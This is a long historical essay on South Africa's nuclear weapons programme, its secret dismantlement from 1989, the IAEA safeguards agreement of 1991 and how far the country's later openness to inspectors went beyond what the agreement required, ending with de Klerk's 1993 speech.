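# Voluntary transparency in South Africa's verified nuclear disarmament

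## South Africa's nuclear weapons and the safeguards it accepted in 1991

South Africa is the only country known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. It built six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989, dismantled them in secret, and joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons on 10 July 1991. On 24 March 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, told Parliament about the former programme, a disclosure the treaty did not require. He also invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and facilities under agreements with states, to see the sites and records.

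### From mining explosives to a deterrent

The weapons grew out of a civilian nuclear industry. South Africa mines a lot of uranium and hoped to earn more by enriching it before selling it. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, traces the industry to the Atomic Energy Board, created in 1948. The board opened a research centre at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, in 1961. In 1970 the government set up a separate enrichment corporation at Valindaba, next to Pelindaba, and Prime Minister John Vorster announced the project to Parliament as a peaceful one. The board and the corporation merged in 1982 to form the AEC, a name that IAEA documents also use for the earlier years.

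South Africa began work on nuclear explosives during the same period. In the 1960s the United States was studying nuclear explosions as a tool for large excavations, and South Africa, with its big mining industry, took up the idea. According to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA Director General's report on his inspectors' findings, a committee looked into the idea in 1969, and the minister responsible for mining permitted secret research and development in March 1971.

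Sources disagree about when the programme's purpose became military. The IAEA team, working from official documents, programme records and interviews, concluded that it changed in 1974, when Vorster approved a limited deterrent. De Klerk gave the same year in his speech. Stumpf says that Vorster approved a programme of peaceful explosives in 1974, and dates the official change to about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), a chronology with sources, gives two other dates, 1973 from an American intelligence report and October 1978 from officials of the state arms company. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a decision, since a prime minister's approval, an official change of aim and a written strategy (which followed in April 1978) can fall in different years. The hardware does not settle the date, because the same device and test shaft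 would have served both peaceful and military purposes.

South Africa prepared to test a nuclear device. By 1977 it had sunk two shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, and the AEC had built a full-size device without highly enriched uranium. A Soviet satellite detected the site that summer, the great powers protested, and South Africa abandoned the site. In November 1979 the AEC completed the first device with a highly enriched uranium core. It was meant for an underground demonstration if the government ever wanted one, and the AEC never converted it into a weapon that an aircraft could carry.

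That same year the government gave Armscor, the state arms company, the job of building further devices. Armscor built a factory called Circle about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba and opened it in May 1981, while the AEC continued to supply the uranium. The IAEA dates the second device to December 1982 and four more to between 1987 and 1989. Stumpf describes this as an orderly pace of somewhat less than one a year. But Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who served on the IAEA team in 1993, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that a trial in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect, and that Armscor finished no complete device until 1988. The IAEA also mentions a long delay, which it attributes to a demanding programme of safety and security engineering, and its dates fit Kelley's account better than Stumpf's. All three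 accounts give the same total.

In September 1985 President P. W. Botha's government limited the programme to seven devices of one simple type but allowed some research on more advanced designs to continue. Armscor built a second complex for that research, the Advena Central Laboratories, near Circle. Construction was just finishing when the government cancelled the programme, and the IAEA judged that Advena had played little part in it. At the programme's peak, about 400 people worked on the weapons, according to Barletta and Ellington.

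Production stopped in November 1989, two months after de Klerk took office. By then South Africa had completed six devices: the 1979 demonstration device and five that could be delivered. It also had the uranium core and some of the other parts for a seventh.

### What an enrichment plant takes in and puts out

Mined uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. An enrichment plant uses the difference in weight to partly separate them over many small steps.

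The plant takes in natural uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and produces two streams. The product contains a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the other stream, called depleted uranium or tails, contains a smaller share. Product with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium, and product with 20 per cent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU).

Enrichment moves uranium-235 about without making or destroying any. If F, P and T are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the tails, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each, then, leaving losses aside:

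F = P + T

F·x(feed) = P·x(product) + T·x(tails)

From these two lines it follows that the feed needed for each kilogram of product is

F / P = (x(product) − x(tails)) / (x(feed) − x(tails)).

If the tails hold 0.3 per cent uranium-235 (a round figure for illustration) and natural uranium holds 0.711 per cent, making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 80 per cent takes about 194 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves about 193 kilograms of tails. A kilogram of power-station fuel at 3.25 per cent takes only about 7 kilograms of natural uranium. Nearly all the uranium that enters a plant making HEU therefore comes out as tails, and someone who can measure the feed and the tails can estimate how much HEU the plant made.

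All the HEU that South Africa produced came from the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, also known as the Y Plant. Stumpf dates the start of construction to 1971, full operation to March 1977 and the first small withdrawal of HEU to January 1978. In August 1979 the gas inside the plant reacted with the hydrogen that carried it. The plant shut down and delivered no more HEU until July 1981. For part of 1986 it made low-enriched uranium instead, at 3.25 per cent, for trial fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station. It also made uranium at 45 per cent for SAFARI, a research reactor at Pelindaba, after the United States stopped supplying fuel in 1976. The core of the first device was at about 80 per cent. The SAFARI material and the device core both count as HEU, so not all of the country's HEU was weapons material.

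A second, much larger enrichment plant, which the IAEA calls semi-commercial, made low-enriched uranium for Koeberg. It reached full production in 1988 and closed in 1995.

### Safeguards, old and new

The NPT came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It must promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the technical measures the IAEA uses to verify such promises. South Africa therefore could not join and keep its six devices.

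South Africa had been under an older kind of safeguards, known as item-specific, since 1965. Under an item-specific agreement, inspectors deal only with the facilities, equipment or material that the agreement names, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The SAFARI research reactor came under these safeguards when it started up. The Koeberg power station came under them through an agreement between the IAEA, France (whose industry supplied the reactors) and South Africa, which covered only that station and which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement of 5 January 1977* (1977). No agreement covered the pilot enrichment plant. In a 1984 statement reproduced by South African History Online (SAHO), South Africa said that it was discussing safeguards with the IAEA for the semi-commercial enrichment plant but not for the pilot plant. Inspectors could therefore track the fuel at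 SAFARI but had no right to enter the pilot plant at the neighbouring site, which was producing material for bombs.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind the NPT requires, removes that gap. It applies to all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities in the state, whether or not the state has declared it. A government cannot exempt uranium merely by calling it military. The IAEA allows an exception for permitted military uses such as submarine propulsion, but the state must negotiate a separate arrangement and may not use the material for explosives.

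South Africa signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September 1991, and it took effect the same day. The text is in the IAEA's *Agreement of 16 September 1991* (1991, INFCIRC/394). A state's first duty under a comprehensive agreement is to submit an initial report listing all its nuclear material, which inspectors can then check. South Africa's report listed what it held on 30 September 1991.

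### Correct and complete

Inspectors can ask whether a list like that is correct, meaning that everything on it exists in the amounts and places given. They can also ask whether it is complete, meaning that nothing is missing from it.

A declaration can be correct but incomplete. Suppose a taxpayer declares one bank account with 5,000 pounds in it, and the bank confirms the figure. The bank can't confirm that the taxpayer has no other accounts elsewhere. To check that, the tax office would have to compare what the person earned over the years with what he spent and saved, and look for a gap. Even a close match would leave some doubt, because small sums can be missed. Similarly, the IAEA says safeguards offer credible but not absolute assurance.

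For its first twenty years of comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Its inspectors examined declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time. They had the legal authority to look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country, but by custom they did not. In 1991 they uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member whose declared material the IAEA had been inspecting. Those inspections had not revealed the programme. On 18 July 1991, eight days after South Africa joined the NPT, the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the IAEA, condemned Iraq for failing to declare material and activities.

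South Africa was therefore an early test of whether the IAEA could do better. It was a hard test because no inspector had watched the country's HEU production, which went back to 1978. According to the preface to Kelley's study, most analysts inside and outside governments had already assumed in the 1980s that a weapons programme existed. That September, four days after the signature, the Agency's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, adopted a resolution. Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), three IAEA officials who worked on the case, report in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* that it called for early application of the agreement and a check that the inventory of installations and material was complete. The resolution did not mention weapons. De Klerk's government had not yet admitted to having had any, for both domestic and foreign reasons.

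The dates below follow the IAEA's chronology and Stumpf's account. Barletta and Ellington date the initial report to 10 October 1991, but Stumpf and the IAEA, which received the report, both give 30 October. The last HEU left Armscor about eight weeks after South Africa joined the NPT and ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves in principle a plan to dismantle the weapons; production stops |
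| 1 February 1990 | The pilot enrichment plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders in writing the dismantling of the six devices and the unfinished seventh |
| July 1990 | Work on dismantling the first device begins |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last HEU from the weapons returns from Armscor to the AEC |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa signs its comprehensive safeguards agreement |
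| 20 September 1991 | The IAEA General Conference asks for a check of completeness |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa submits its initial report |
| November 1991 | IAEA inspections under the new agreement begin |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk announces the former programme to Parliament |

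## What South Africa had to reveal and what it offered beyond that

In its initial report of October 1991, South Africa listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium that it had never declared. It did not have to say what the uranium had been for. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, observers abroad correctly concluded that it came from a weapons programme.

### What the agreement required

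Article III of the NPT requires safeguards on source and special fissionable material, which means natural and depleted uranium, thorium, enriched uranium and plutonium. In South Africa's agreement, whose official French text is the IAEA's *Accord du 16 septembre 1991* (1991), nearly every duty to disclose likewise concerns nuclear material, or a building because it holds such material.

Article 62 of the safeguards agreement required South Africa to list the nuclear material it held on the last day of the month in which the agreement took effect, and to send the list within thirty days of that date. The list therefore covered holdings as of 30 September 1991 and was due on 30 October, the day South Africa submitted it. Under Article 41, the IAEA then used the list to draw up a single inventory, regardless of the material's origin. The HEU from the weapons was already back at the AEC, so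 it was listed as ordinary stock. South Africa had to declare all of this HEU but did not have to disclose that it had been used in weapons.

The date the agreement took effect also determined which buildings South Africa had to list. Article 98 defines a facility as a reactor, an enrichment plant, one of several other named types of plant, or any place that habitually uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. For enriched uranium, the effective weight is the actual weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. At 80 per cent enrichment, one effective kilogram is about 1.6 kilograms of uranium (1 ÷ 0.8²), so Armscor's Circle factory would easily have qualified while it was making bomb cores. But the IAEA found that Armscor had completely decontaminated the factory, and moved its melting and casting equipment to the AEC, before the agreement took effect. South Africa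 did not have to list the factory because no nuclear material was in use there by then. If the agreement had taken effect a year earlier, the government would have had to declare the uranium while Armscor still had it.

Stumpf argues that South Africa had no obligation to reveal the weapons programme, because the NPT applies only from the date a state joins and South Africa had ended the programme by then. Kelley, the former inspector, also finds no such obligation in the treaty or in the safeguards agreement. The text supports them, since no article deals with a state's past weapons work.

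| Kind of disclosure | What the agreement required | What South Africa did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material held on 30 September 1991 | A full list by 30 October 1991 (Articles 41 and 62) | Submitted the list on the last day allowed |
| Facilities with nuclear material | Design information and access for inspectors (Articles 8, 42, 43, 48 and 76) | Listed them, including the closed pilot enrichment plant |
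| Uranium ore plants | No entry in the initial report (Articles 33 and 34) | Let inspectors visit a plant near Johannesburg |
| The past weapons programme | Nothing | Announced it in March 1993 and briefed the inspectors |
| Plant records more than five years old | Nothing (Article 53 sets a minimum of five years) | Opened records going back to the mid-1970s |
| Non-nuclear workshops and military sites | Nothing, unless they held nuclear material or became the subject of a special inspection (Articles 73, 76 and 77) | Admitted inspectors to every site they asked to see |
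| Interviews with staff | Nothing explicit (Articles 74 and 75 do not list interviews) | Made leading staff available |
| Destroyed or converted equipment | Nothing | Showed surviving parts and log books, and explained what had become of the machines |

The five-year rule may even overstate South Africa's duty to share records. Article 74 lets inspectors examine the records that a state keeps under the agreement, and no such agreement covered the enrichment plants before September 1991. On a strict reading, South Africa provided the earlier plant records voluntarily. Those records might no longer have existed, but *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the IAEA inspectors' first report on completeness, noted that many from the 1970s had "fortunately" survived. Inspectors later used them to reconstruct how much HEU the pilot plant had made.

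It is less clear whether South Africa had to allow interviews. Articles 74 and 75 allow inspectors to examine records, measure material, take samples, check instruments, install seals and use other objective methods that have proved technically workable. An interview with a retired bomb designer would be hard to count as one of those other methods. Article 69 obliges the government to clarify its reports when the IAEA asks, but the government can choose who answers. In 1993 inspectors spoke to the principal staff at the weapons sites, and the IAEA based its history of the programme partly on what the staff said.

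The IAEA assessed the weapons programme at South Africa's invitation. It cited both its rights under the agreement and the government's stated policy of transparency as grounds for its objectives. The agreement clearly covered one objective, which was to make sure that all the programme's nuclear material was back in peaceful use and under safeguards. It is much harder to find an article that covers the destruction of non-nuclear bomb parts or the accuracy of South Africa's account of its past.

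South Africa also moved faster than it had to. It signed its safeguards agreement 68 days after joining the NPT. (Stumpf twice gives the interval as seven weeks, but it was nearly ten.) The treaty allows 18 months from the start of negotiations. Counted from the day South Africa joined, that period would have ended in January 1993. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991, the American delegate praised the speed and said it should set the standard for other countries.

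### Resolution 567

Many other delegates at that Conference were warier. On 20 September 1991, they adopted resolution GC(XXXV)/RES/567, published as the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1991), at least the ninth resolution on the subject since 1983. Its two requests were that the IAEA's Director General ensure early implementation of the safeguards agreement, and that he verify "the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations and material" and report back within a year. The preamble describes full disclosure of installations and materials as essential to the region's peace and security, but the resolution places no new duty on South Africa.

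Under the resolution, South Africa still had to declare only what the agreement required. But the Director General now had to tell the Conference whether anything was missing, so his inspectors would have to work out what the enrichment plants had produced since the 1970s. For that they needed old records and explanations, nearly all of which had to come from South Africa, so the country now had more to prove.

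The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Plenary Meeting* (1992) shows that some governments wanted to know more than the draft text called for. Zaire introduced the draft for the African Group and said that South Africa's progress did not yet go far enough. Zambia's delegate said the aim was to establish whether South Africa was joining the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state or a non-nuclear-weapon state, which was a question about bombs.

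India objected that the IAEA had no authority to make such a check. Its delegate argued that safeguards begin with a state's request, and that the NPT's members were responsible for verifying that South Africa had declared everything. Brazil, with support from Argentina and Pakistan, joined the consensus but stated for the record that the request fell outside the Director General's mandate and should not set a precedent. None of these four countries belonged to the NPT at the time, and each had reasons to resist wider inspections.

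Article 2 of the agreement is a fairly good answer to India. It gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to see that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in South Africa's peaceful activities. The IAEA could hardly meet that obligation without asking whether the list was complete. On this reading, the Conference told the Director General to use a power he already had and gave him a deadline.

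### The standing invitation

South Africa also offered the IAEA access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", according to Stumpf. The government could therefore judge which requests were reasonable. In 1993 the IAEA described the offer as full access to any place connected with the former weapons programme, with requests for other places to be settled case by case. Access was also subject to some agreed limits, mainly concerning foreign suppliers and military delivery systems.

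The offer went well beyond ordinary inspection. While checking the initial report, inspectors may visit only places where that report, or an inspection arising from it, shows that there is nuclear material, and they must give at least a week's notice. Once the two sides agree on detailed arrangements for a plant, routine inspectors may visit only specified points in it and examine its records. They would have no routine right to enter an army depot with no known uranium in it.

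The agreement provides for such cases through what it calls a special inspection. The IAEA must first judge that its information, including South Africa's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for it to do its job. The two sides then consult immediately, and the IAEA can get access to more places or information only if South Africa agrees. If South Africa refuses, the dispute can go to the Board of Governors and then to arbitration. If the Board decides that a step is essential and urgent, it can call on South Africa to take it without waiting for the arbitrators. If the IAEA still can't verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, the Board can report the matter under the IAEA's Statute, a route that leads to the UN Security Council.

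Special inspections are a slow and public way to gain access. Kelley counts only two in about fifty years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the IAEA has in practice forfeited the right to conduct them by not using it. The agency prefers what he calls a transparency visit, an informal visit that both sides can describe as voluntary and use to settle a question in private. Stumpf, too, thought special inspections easily turned into confrontations.

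South Africa's invitation to inspect sites did not, however, commit it to explaining what inspectors saw. In 1992, acting on information they had received, inspectors asked to see Vastrap, the old test site in the Kalahari, and South Africa took them there. They saw a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor and were told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. Stumpf later wrote that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the two test shafts, and this was almost certainly the same building. The inspectors had full access to the site but left without learning what was under the building.

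A government can also withdraw an invitation whenever it likes. If South Africa had closed a workshop to visitors in 1994, it would have broken no agreement, and the IAEA would have had to rely on its ordinary rights. South Africa can't cancel those rights by itself, because any amendment to the safeguards agreement needs the consent of both sides, and the agreement lasts for as long as South Africa stays in the NPT. This difference mattered in practice because the government that made the offer lost power in the election of April 1994. Nelson Mandela's government chose to continue the policy of transparency. Some of that wider access became a legal right only in September 2002, when South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol.

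The IAEA seems to have understood the danger of relying on goodwill. It wrote in 1993 that it would use the invitation "without prejudice" to its rights under the agreement, so that accepting the invitation would not mean giving up those rights. Kelley similarly concludes from his own inspections that rights are hard to recover once inspectors have given them away. For a few years, though, the invitation was more useful to the IAEA than the right to special inspections. Inspectors could visit explosives test sites and weapons vaults that held no nuclear material without having to win a dispute first.

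### How far the openness was voluntary

Everything in the table beyond the material and the facilities was legally voluntary, but the plant records suggest that South Africa would not have offered as much without pressure. The IAEA reported that South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot enrichment plant. The inspectors welcomed the offer but said it was not enough. South Africa then agreed to add the plant's accounts and electricity use, the earlier records of the semi-commercial plant, the history of its uranium movements and imports, and its own past figures for material it could not account for. No article obliged it to do so, but the Director General had to report to the Conference in September 1992, and a report that South Africa was holding back the evidence would have cast doubt on the whole declaration.

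Stumpf complained of "a lot of unnecessary international pressure" during the investigation, and thought that in other circumstances it might have derailed the process. He also maintains that the government adopted its policy of transparency before it joined the NPT, and therefore before the resolution. That may be true, but it rests on his word. In September 1991 the Conference noted a commitment to implement the safeguards agreement early and in full, which was a commitment to meet an existing obligation promptly.

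The resolution explains less about why South Africa opened its weapons programme to inspectors. The Conference had asked about installations and material, and in September 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that either list was incomplete, although their uranium-235 calculations for the two enrichment plants still showed gaps. A further resolution that month, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), took note of their report and repeated that full disclosure was essential, now also for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa, but it asked South Africa only to continue to cooperate. De Klerk's announcement came six months later. Suspicion of a weapons programme remained, and the unexplained gaps gave inspectors a reason to keep asking. Even so, no IAEA demand obliged South Africa to let them question its bomb designers or read the log books of its weapons. Kelley thinks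 the government considered full cooperation to be in the national interest, which fits the evidence for this part of the disclosure better than compulsion does.

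## From secret dismantlement to public admission, 1989 to 1993

More than three years passed between de Klerk's approval of the dismantling and his admission that the weapons had existed. Giving up the weapons, keeping this secret and later disclosing it were separate decisions, so a motive that explains one may not explain the others.

### The decisions of 1989 and 1990

De Klerk raised the subject of the weapons with his senior aides in September 1989. Barletta and Ellington, citing a newspaper article, report him as saying that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear programme. He then asked a committee of experts from the AEC, Armscor and the defence force to weigh keeping the weapons against joining the NPT. According to *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993), the committee recommended in November that the government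 dismantle everything and publicise neither the weapons nor their destruction.

A second group, apparently the steering committee that Stumpf chaired, worked out a timetable and the earliest date South Africa could join the treaty. It expected the job to take about 18 months. Stumpf treats 26 February 1990, the date of de Klerk's written order, as the official end of the programme.

The planners could first destroy half of every device, which would have disarmed the country quickly, or they could take apart one complete device at a time. De Klerk chose the slower method. As Barletta and Ellington point out, it left South Africa with a nuclear deterrent until the last weapon was gone. The government kept some weapons in reserve for most of a year, even though it had concluded that it no longer needed them. Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist whom de Klerk had appointed to audit the work, thought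 the slower method would also give the staff time to get used to the decision.

### Why South Africa gave up the weapons

De Klerk's explanation began with the end of the military threat. The weapons were meant to force the West to help South Africa, so they were useful only while there was a threat that might lead the West to intervene. Stumpf describes a strategy in three phases. In the first, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had the weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell Western governments about them, above all the United States. If those governments still did not intervene, it would announce the weapons publicly or explode one underground.

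*South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) shows how closely the government's behaviour followed that threat. Pabian, an American government analyst, had tracked the programme for more than twenty years. By late May 1988, he writes, about 12,000 Cuban troops held a front in southern Angola, near the border with South African-controlled Namibia. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 5 August. Eight days later the foreign minister, Pik Botha, who was in Vienna to discuss joining the NPT, told reporters that South Africa could make a nuclear weapon "should we want to". In September and October, with Cuban tank brigades still within 200 kilometres of the border, South Africa put up the shed at Vastrap and reopened one of the test shafts. Stumpf dates this work to 1987, but Pabian's later information points to 1988. A peace settlement followed on 22 December, and de Klerk approved the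 dismantling eleven months later.

Pabian attributes the decision largely to this settlement and to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The second cause is better described as Soviet decline, because the Soviet Union broke up only in December 1991, after South Africa had dismantled its devices. The government had seen that decline by November 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell.

The programme also continued for most of a year after the settlement in Angola had ended the threat, because P. W. Botha's government kept it going. David Albright wrote in a 1994 report for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that in the late 1980s Armscor was preparing to replace all seven planned devices with improved ones by about 2000. Although peace in Angola had made the weapons unnecessary, South Africa got rid of them only under a new president.

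De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and he later called the deterrent "not only superfluous, but in fact an obstacle" to foreign relations. Some evidence from before he spoke publicly supports this. An American law in force since January 1987 banned nuclear cooperation with South Africa until it signed the NPT. Stumpf says that the government had seen no benefit in signing while apartheid lasted, since other countries would have shunned it anyway, and that domestic reform changed this. Approval came quickly once de Klerk decided to join. President George H. W. Bush, in his *Statement on South Africa's Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1991), praised de Klerk's "statesmanship and vision" on 28 June, twelve days before South Africa joined and well before it admitted to having built weapons.

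Many observers have suspected that South Africa also disarmed to keep the bomb from a future government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement. Pabian thinks that de Klerk's government must have worried about extremists, black or white, inheriting the weapons, though he concedes that it never officially said so. His most direct evidence is a report that one South African official attributed the decision to join the treaty to "concern" for the future. De Klerk denies this motive. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* records his denial but doubts that the security services shared his reasoning.

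The timing neither supports nor excludes fear of an ANC bomb as a motive. The ANC was still illegal when de Klerk approved the dismantling, but he lifted the ban less than three months later and may well have been planning to. The government's handling of the uranium is better evidence. South Africa melted down the cores and kept the metal at Pelindaba, where the next government would inherit it. Albright cites preliminary estimates that the seven devices contained enough HEU for 14 weapons of a more efficient design. A government acting mainly out of fear of an ANC bomb would probably have sent that material abroad. Safeguards made it harder for any successor to misuse the metal, so fear may have added to the case for joining the treaty, but it doesn't look like the main reason.

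Cost explains very little of the decision to disarm. Foreign Affairs puts the programme's total cost at about 750 million rand, less than half a per cent of defence spending, although the ANC suspected that the real figure was higher. *Role of moral foundations in the nuclear disarmament of South Africa* (Das, 2022) adds the worldwide campaign by domestic and transnational movements to the usual list of causes. The campaign's clearest link to the nuclear decision is the isolation that de Klerk wanted to end, so it supports the explanation that South Africa disarmed to gain acceptance abroad.

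The end of the threat and the hope of international acceptance together explain South Africa's disarmament better than either does alone. The 1988 settlement made it less risky to give up the weapons, and de Klerk's reforms meant the country had more to gain from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it could not do while it kept them. Neither change required the government to disclose that the weapons had existed.

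### Why it kept the dismantling secret

The government planned the work so that inspectors would arrive after the evidence was gone. According to Foreign Affairs, it wanted the weapons factories cleaned, the uranium melted down and stored, the equipment removed and the technical drawings destroyed before any safeguards agreement. It therefore seems deliberate that the Circle factory fell outside the 1991 declaration.

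According to Albright, who visited the sites afterwards, workers in Circle's main uranium workshop removed walls and broke up the concrete floor until radioactivity fell to its natural level. An Armscor official told him that they wanted the room clean enough to plausibly deny the programme. Trucks took the uranium to Pelindaba at night. Soldiers guarded the road at first, but Armscor stopped using them after people living nearby noticed them and one demanded to know what was going on.

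In November 1989 the government decided to announce nothing before joining the NPT. When it joined in 1991, Stumpf says, it considered a public admission "very carefully" and rejected it, mainly for two reasons. Albright, citing Stumpf, gives what are probably the same two. The government feared that an admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, and political strife at home made the programme hard to acknowledge.

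The fear of Iraqi-style inspections can only have influenced the second decision. Foreign Affairs lists the inspections in Iraq among the committee's reasons for secrecy in November 1989, but Iraq did not invade Kuwait until August 1990, and inspectors began work there in 1991. The article probably combines the two decisions. The domestic reason could have applied at both dates, since de Klerk was about to open negotiations on the country's political future in 1989 and was well into them by 1991.

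South Africa's legal position was much better than Iraq's. South Africa had built its weapons before joining the NPT, while Iraq had hidden a weapons programme as a member and faced inspections ordered by the UN Security Council after losing a war. The fear still had some basis, because the IAEA used the same small group of people in both countries. Demetrius Perricos, a senior inspector, describes them moving "from one plane to another" in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

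It is unclear whether the government always intended to disclose the programme. Stumpf writes that it classified the dismantling as top secret "for the time being", which suggests a postponement. But Albright reports that several people at Armscor did not believe the programme would ever become public, and the digging up of a factory floor also suggests an intent to conceal it permanently. Senior politicians may have left the question open while the people doing the work assumed the programme would stay secret. Stumpf's defence of the secrecy is in tension with a lesson he drew from the case in 1995, that sustained openness with the IAEA makes it considerably easier for a state to give up such weapons.

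### Access without explanation in 1992

South Africa's declared policy of transparency coexisted with concealment at two sites that inspectors visited in 1992.

One was Vastrap, where officials described the shed as an air force store and workshop. Armscor later admitted that it had built the shed to hide its work on a test shaft. According to Albright, the government had wanted to know how soon it could carry out a test, so Armscor had to check whether the shaft was still usable. Technicians pumped out the water and took it away in containers, because wet ground in a desert might have alerted foreign intelligence. They then lowered a probe and found the shaft intact. The military held target practice nearby as cover. Pabian writes that journalists who reached the site just after de Klerk's speech found fibreglass models of tanks and other vehicles scattered there.

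The air force may have been using the shed for storage by 1992. If so, the officials' answer was accurate about the building's current use but misleading, because the inspectors had come to a suspected nuclear test site and nobody mentioned the shaft under the floor. Some of the inspectors' escorts may not have known about the shaft either. Perricos remembers a flight to the test site, in a year he does not give, on which the air force had the wrong coordinates and had to search for it.

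The other visit was to Building 5000, in an isolated valley at Pelindaba. South Africa had not listed the building, and Albright says it did not have to, because the building was no longer a working nuclear facility. The IAEA learned of it from Western intelligence, asked to see it and got permission. Barletta and Ellington date the discovery to 8 October 1992. They write that inspectors found signs of critical assemblies, arrangements of nuclear material that can just sustain a chain reaction, along with testing gear and metalworking equipment. Unnamed sources claimed that technicians had used the equipment to shape spherical cores for a more sophisticated bomb.

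The story that emerged after the admission was less dramatic. In the late 1970s, according to Albright, scientists used Building 5000 to test the uranium for a gun-type device, the simple design South Africa chose, which fires one piece of HEU into another. They briefly let the metal go critical, which gave them confidence in their calculations. An AEC official told him that nobody loaded the facility with HEU again. Armscor also said its work on implosion, which would use a spherical core, never reached a test or a prototype. If these accounts are right, South Africa's silence had allowed its programme to look more advanced than it was.

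Foreign Affairs reports that when de Klerk was later asked why the government had not been candid, he described its earlier answers as neither lies nor the full truth. That is a fair description of the answer at Vastrap, but too generous a description of South Africa's overall conduct in 1992, because the government was inviting the IAEA to confirm that it had nothing to hide.

### How silence became harder to keep

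The strongest hint was the uranium itself. Much of the HEU in the initial report was weapon-grade metal, and there was too much of it for its obvious civilian use, fuelling the SAFARI research reactor. Albright writes that the United States supplied SAFARI with about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade fuel over roughly ten years from 1965. He estimates that the pilot plant made about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 per cent, enough to run the reactor for some forty years at that rate. Seven bomb cores of about 55 kilograms each come to 385 kilograms. The uranium was also more enriched than the fuel that the AEC itself made for SAFARI, which contained only 45 per cent uranium-235.

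Inspectors therefore suspected a weapons programme soon after they arrived in November 1991. They could not say so publicly because the IAEA must keep safeguards information confidential, and South Africa also insisted on strict secrecy. But leaks began almost at once. Newspapers first reported that the stock existed, then later published estimates of its size and descriptions of old weapons buildings at Pelindaba.

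Drawing on what had come out, the ANC charged in late 1992 that the government might have hidden weapon-grade uranium from the IAEA. The government could not easily refute this while inspectors still had an unexplained discrepancy in the enrichment plant's accounts. In December the ANC criticised the government's refusal to publish its nuclear policy, and told an international press conference in Johannesburg that continued secrecy would hold the country hostage to a nuclear threat. Some ANC members also argued that joining the NPT proved little, which Pabian connects with the examples of Iraq and North Korea, both parties to the treaty.

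At about the same time, a counter-story in the press claimed that an ANC government might pass weapons material to Cuba, Libya, Iran or the Palestine Liberation Organization to settle old political debts. The ANC blamed the government's intelligence services for the story. Whoever started it, the government could no longer keep the subject out of politics. Each side now had a reason to accuse the other of being unsafe with uranium that, officially, had never been part of a weapons program.

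American pressure is harder to trace in this last stage. The United States had pressed South Africa for years to join the NPT, and its sanctions made joining more attractive. The most concrete outside contribution to the admission itself is the tip about Building 5000, which Albright credits to Western intelligence without naming a country. The tip showed the South African government that inspectors had sources it did not control.

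Perricos believes that the IAEA would have exposed the programme if de Klerk had not. Recalling the speech, he says "thank god, because otherwise we would have to say it", and explains that nobody makes that much HEU just to feed SAFARI. His remark is good evidence of what the inspectors had concluded, but weaker evidence of what the IAEA would have done. He was speaking years later, and in September 1992 the Agency had told its members only that it had found no sign of an incomplete inventory. If no uranium was missing, the Agency had no clear duty to announce that its purpose was unexplained. But South African officials had been answering the inspectors' questions for more than a year and could probably guess what the inspectors thought.

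### The speech of 24 March 1993

De Klerk told a special joint session of Parliament that South Africa had "at one stage" developed a limited nuclear deterrent. He said that the government had never intended to use its six devices offensively and that in a crisis it would have revealed them in confidence to one or more major powers. By his account, South Africa had never carried out a secret nuclear test, had accounted for all its weapons uranium and had destroyed all hardware and design information. He invited the IAEA in and supported a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of Africa.

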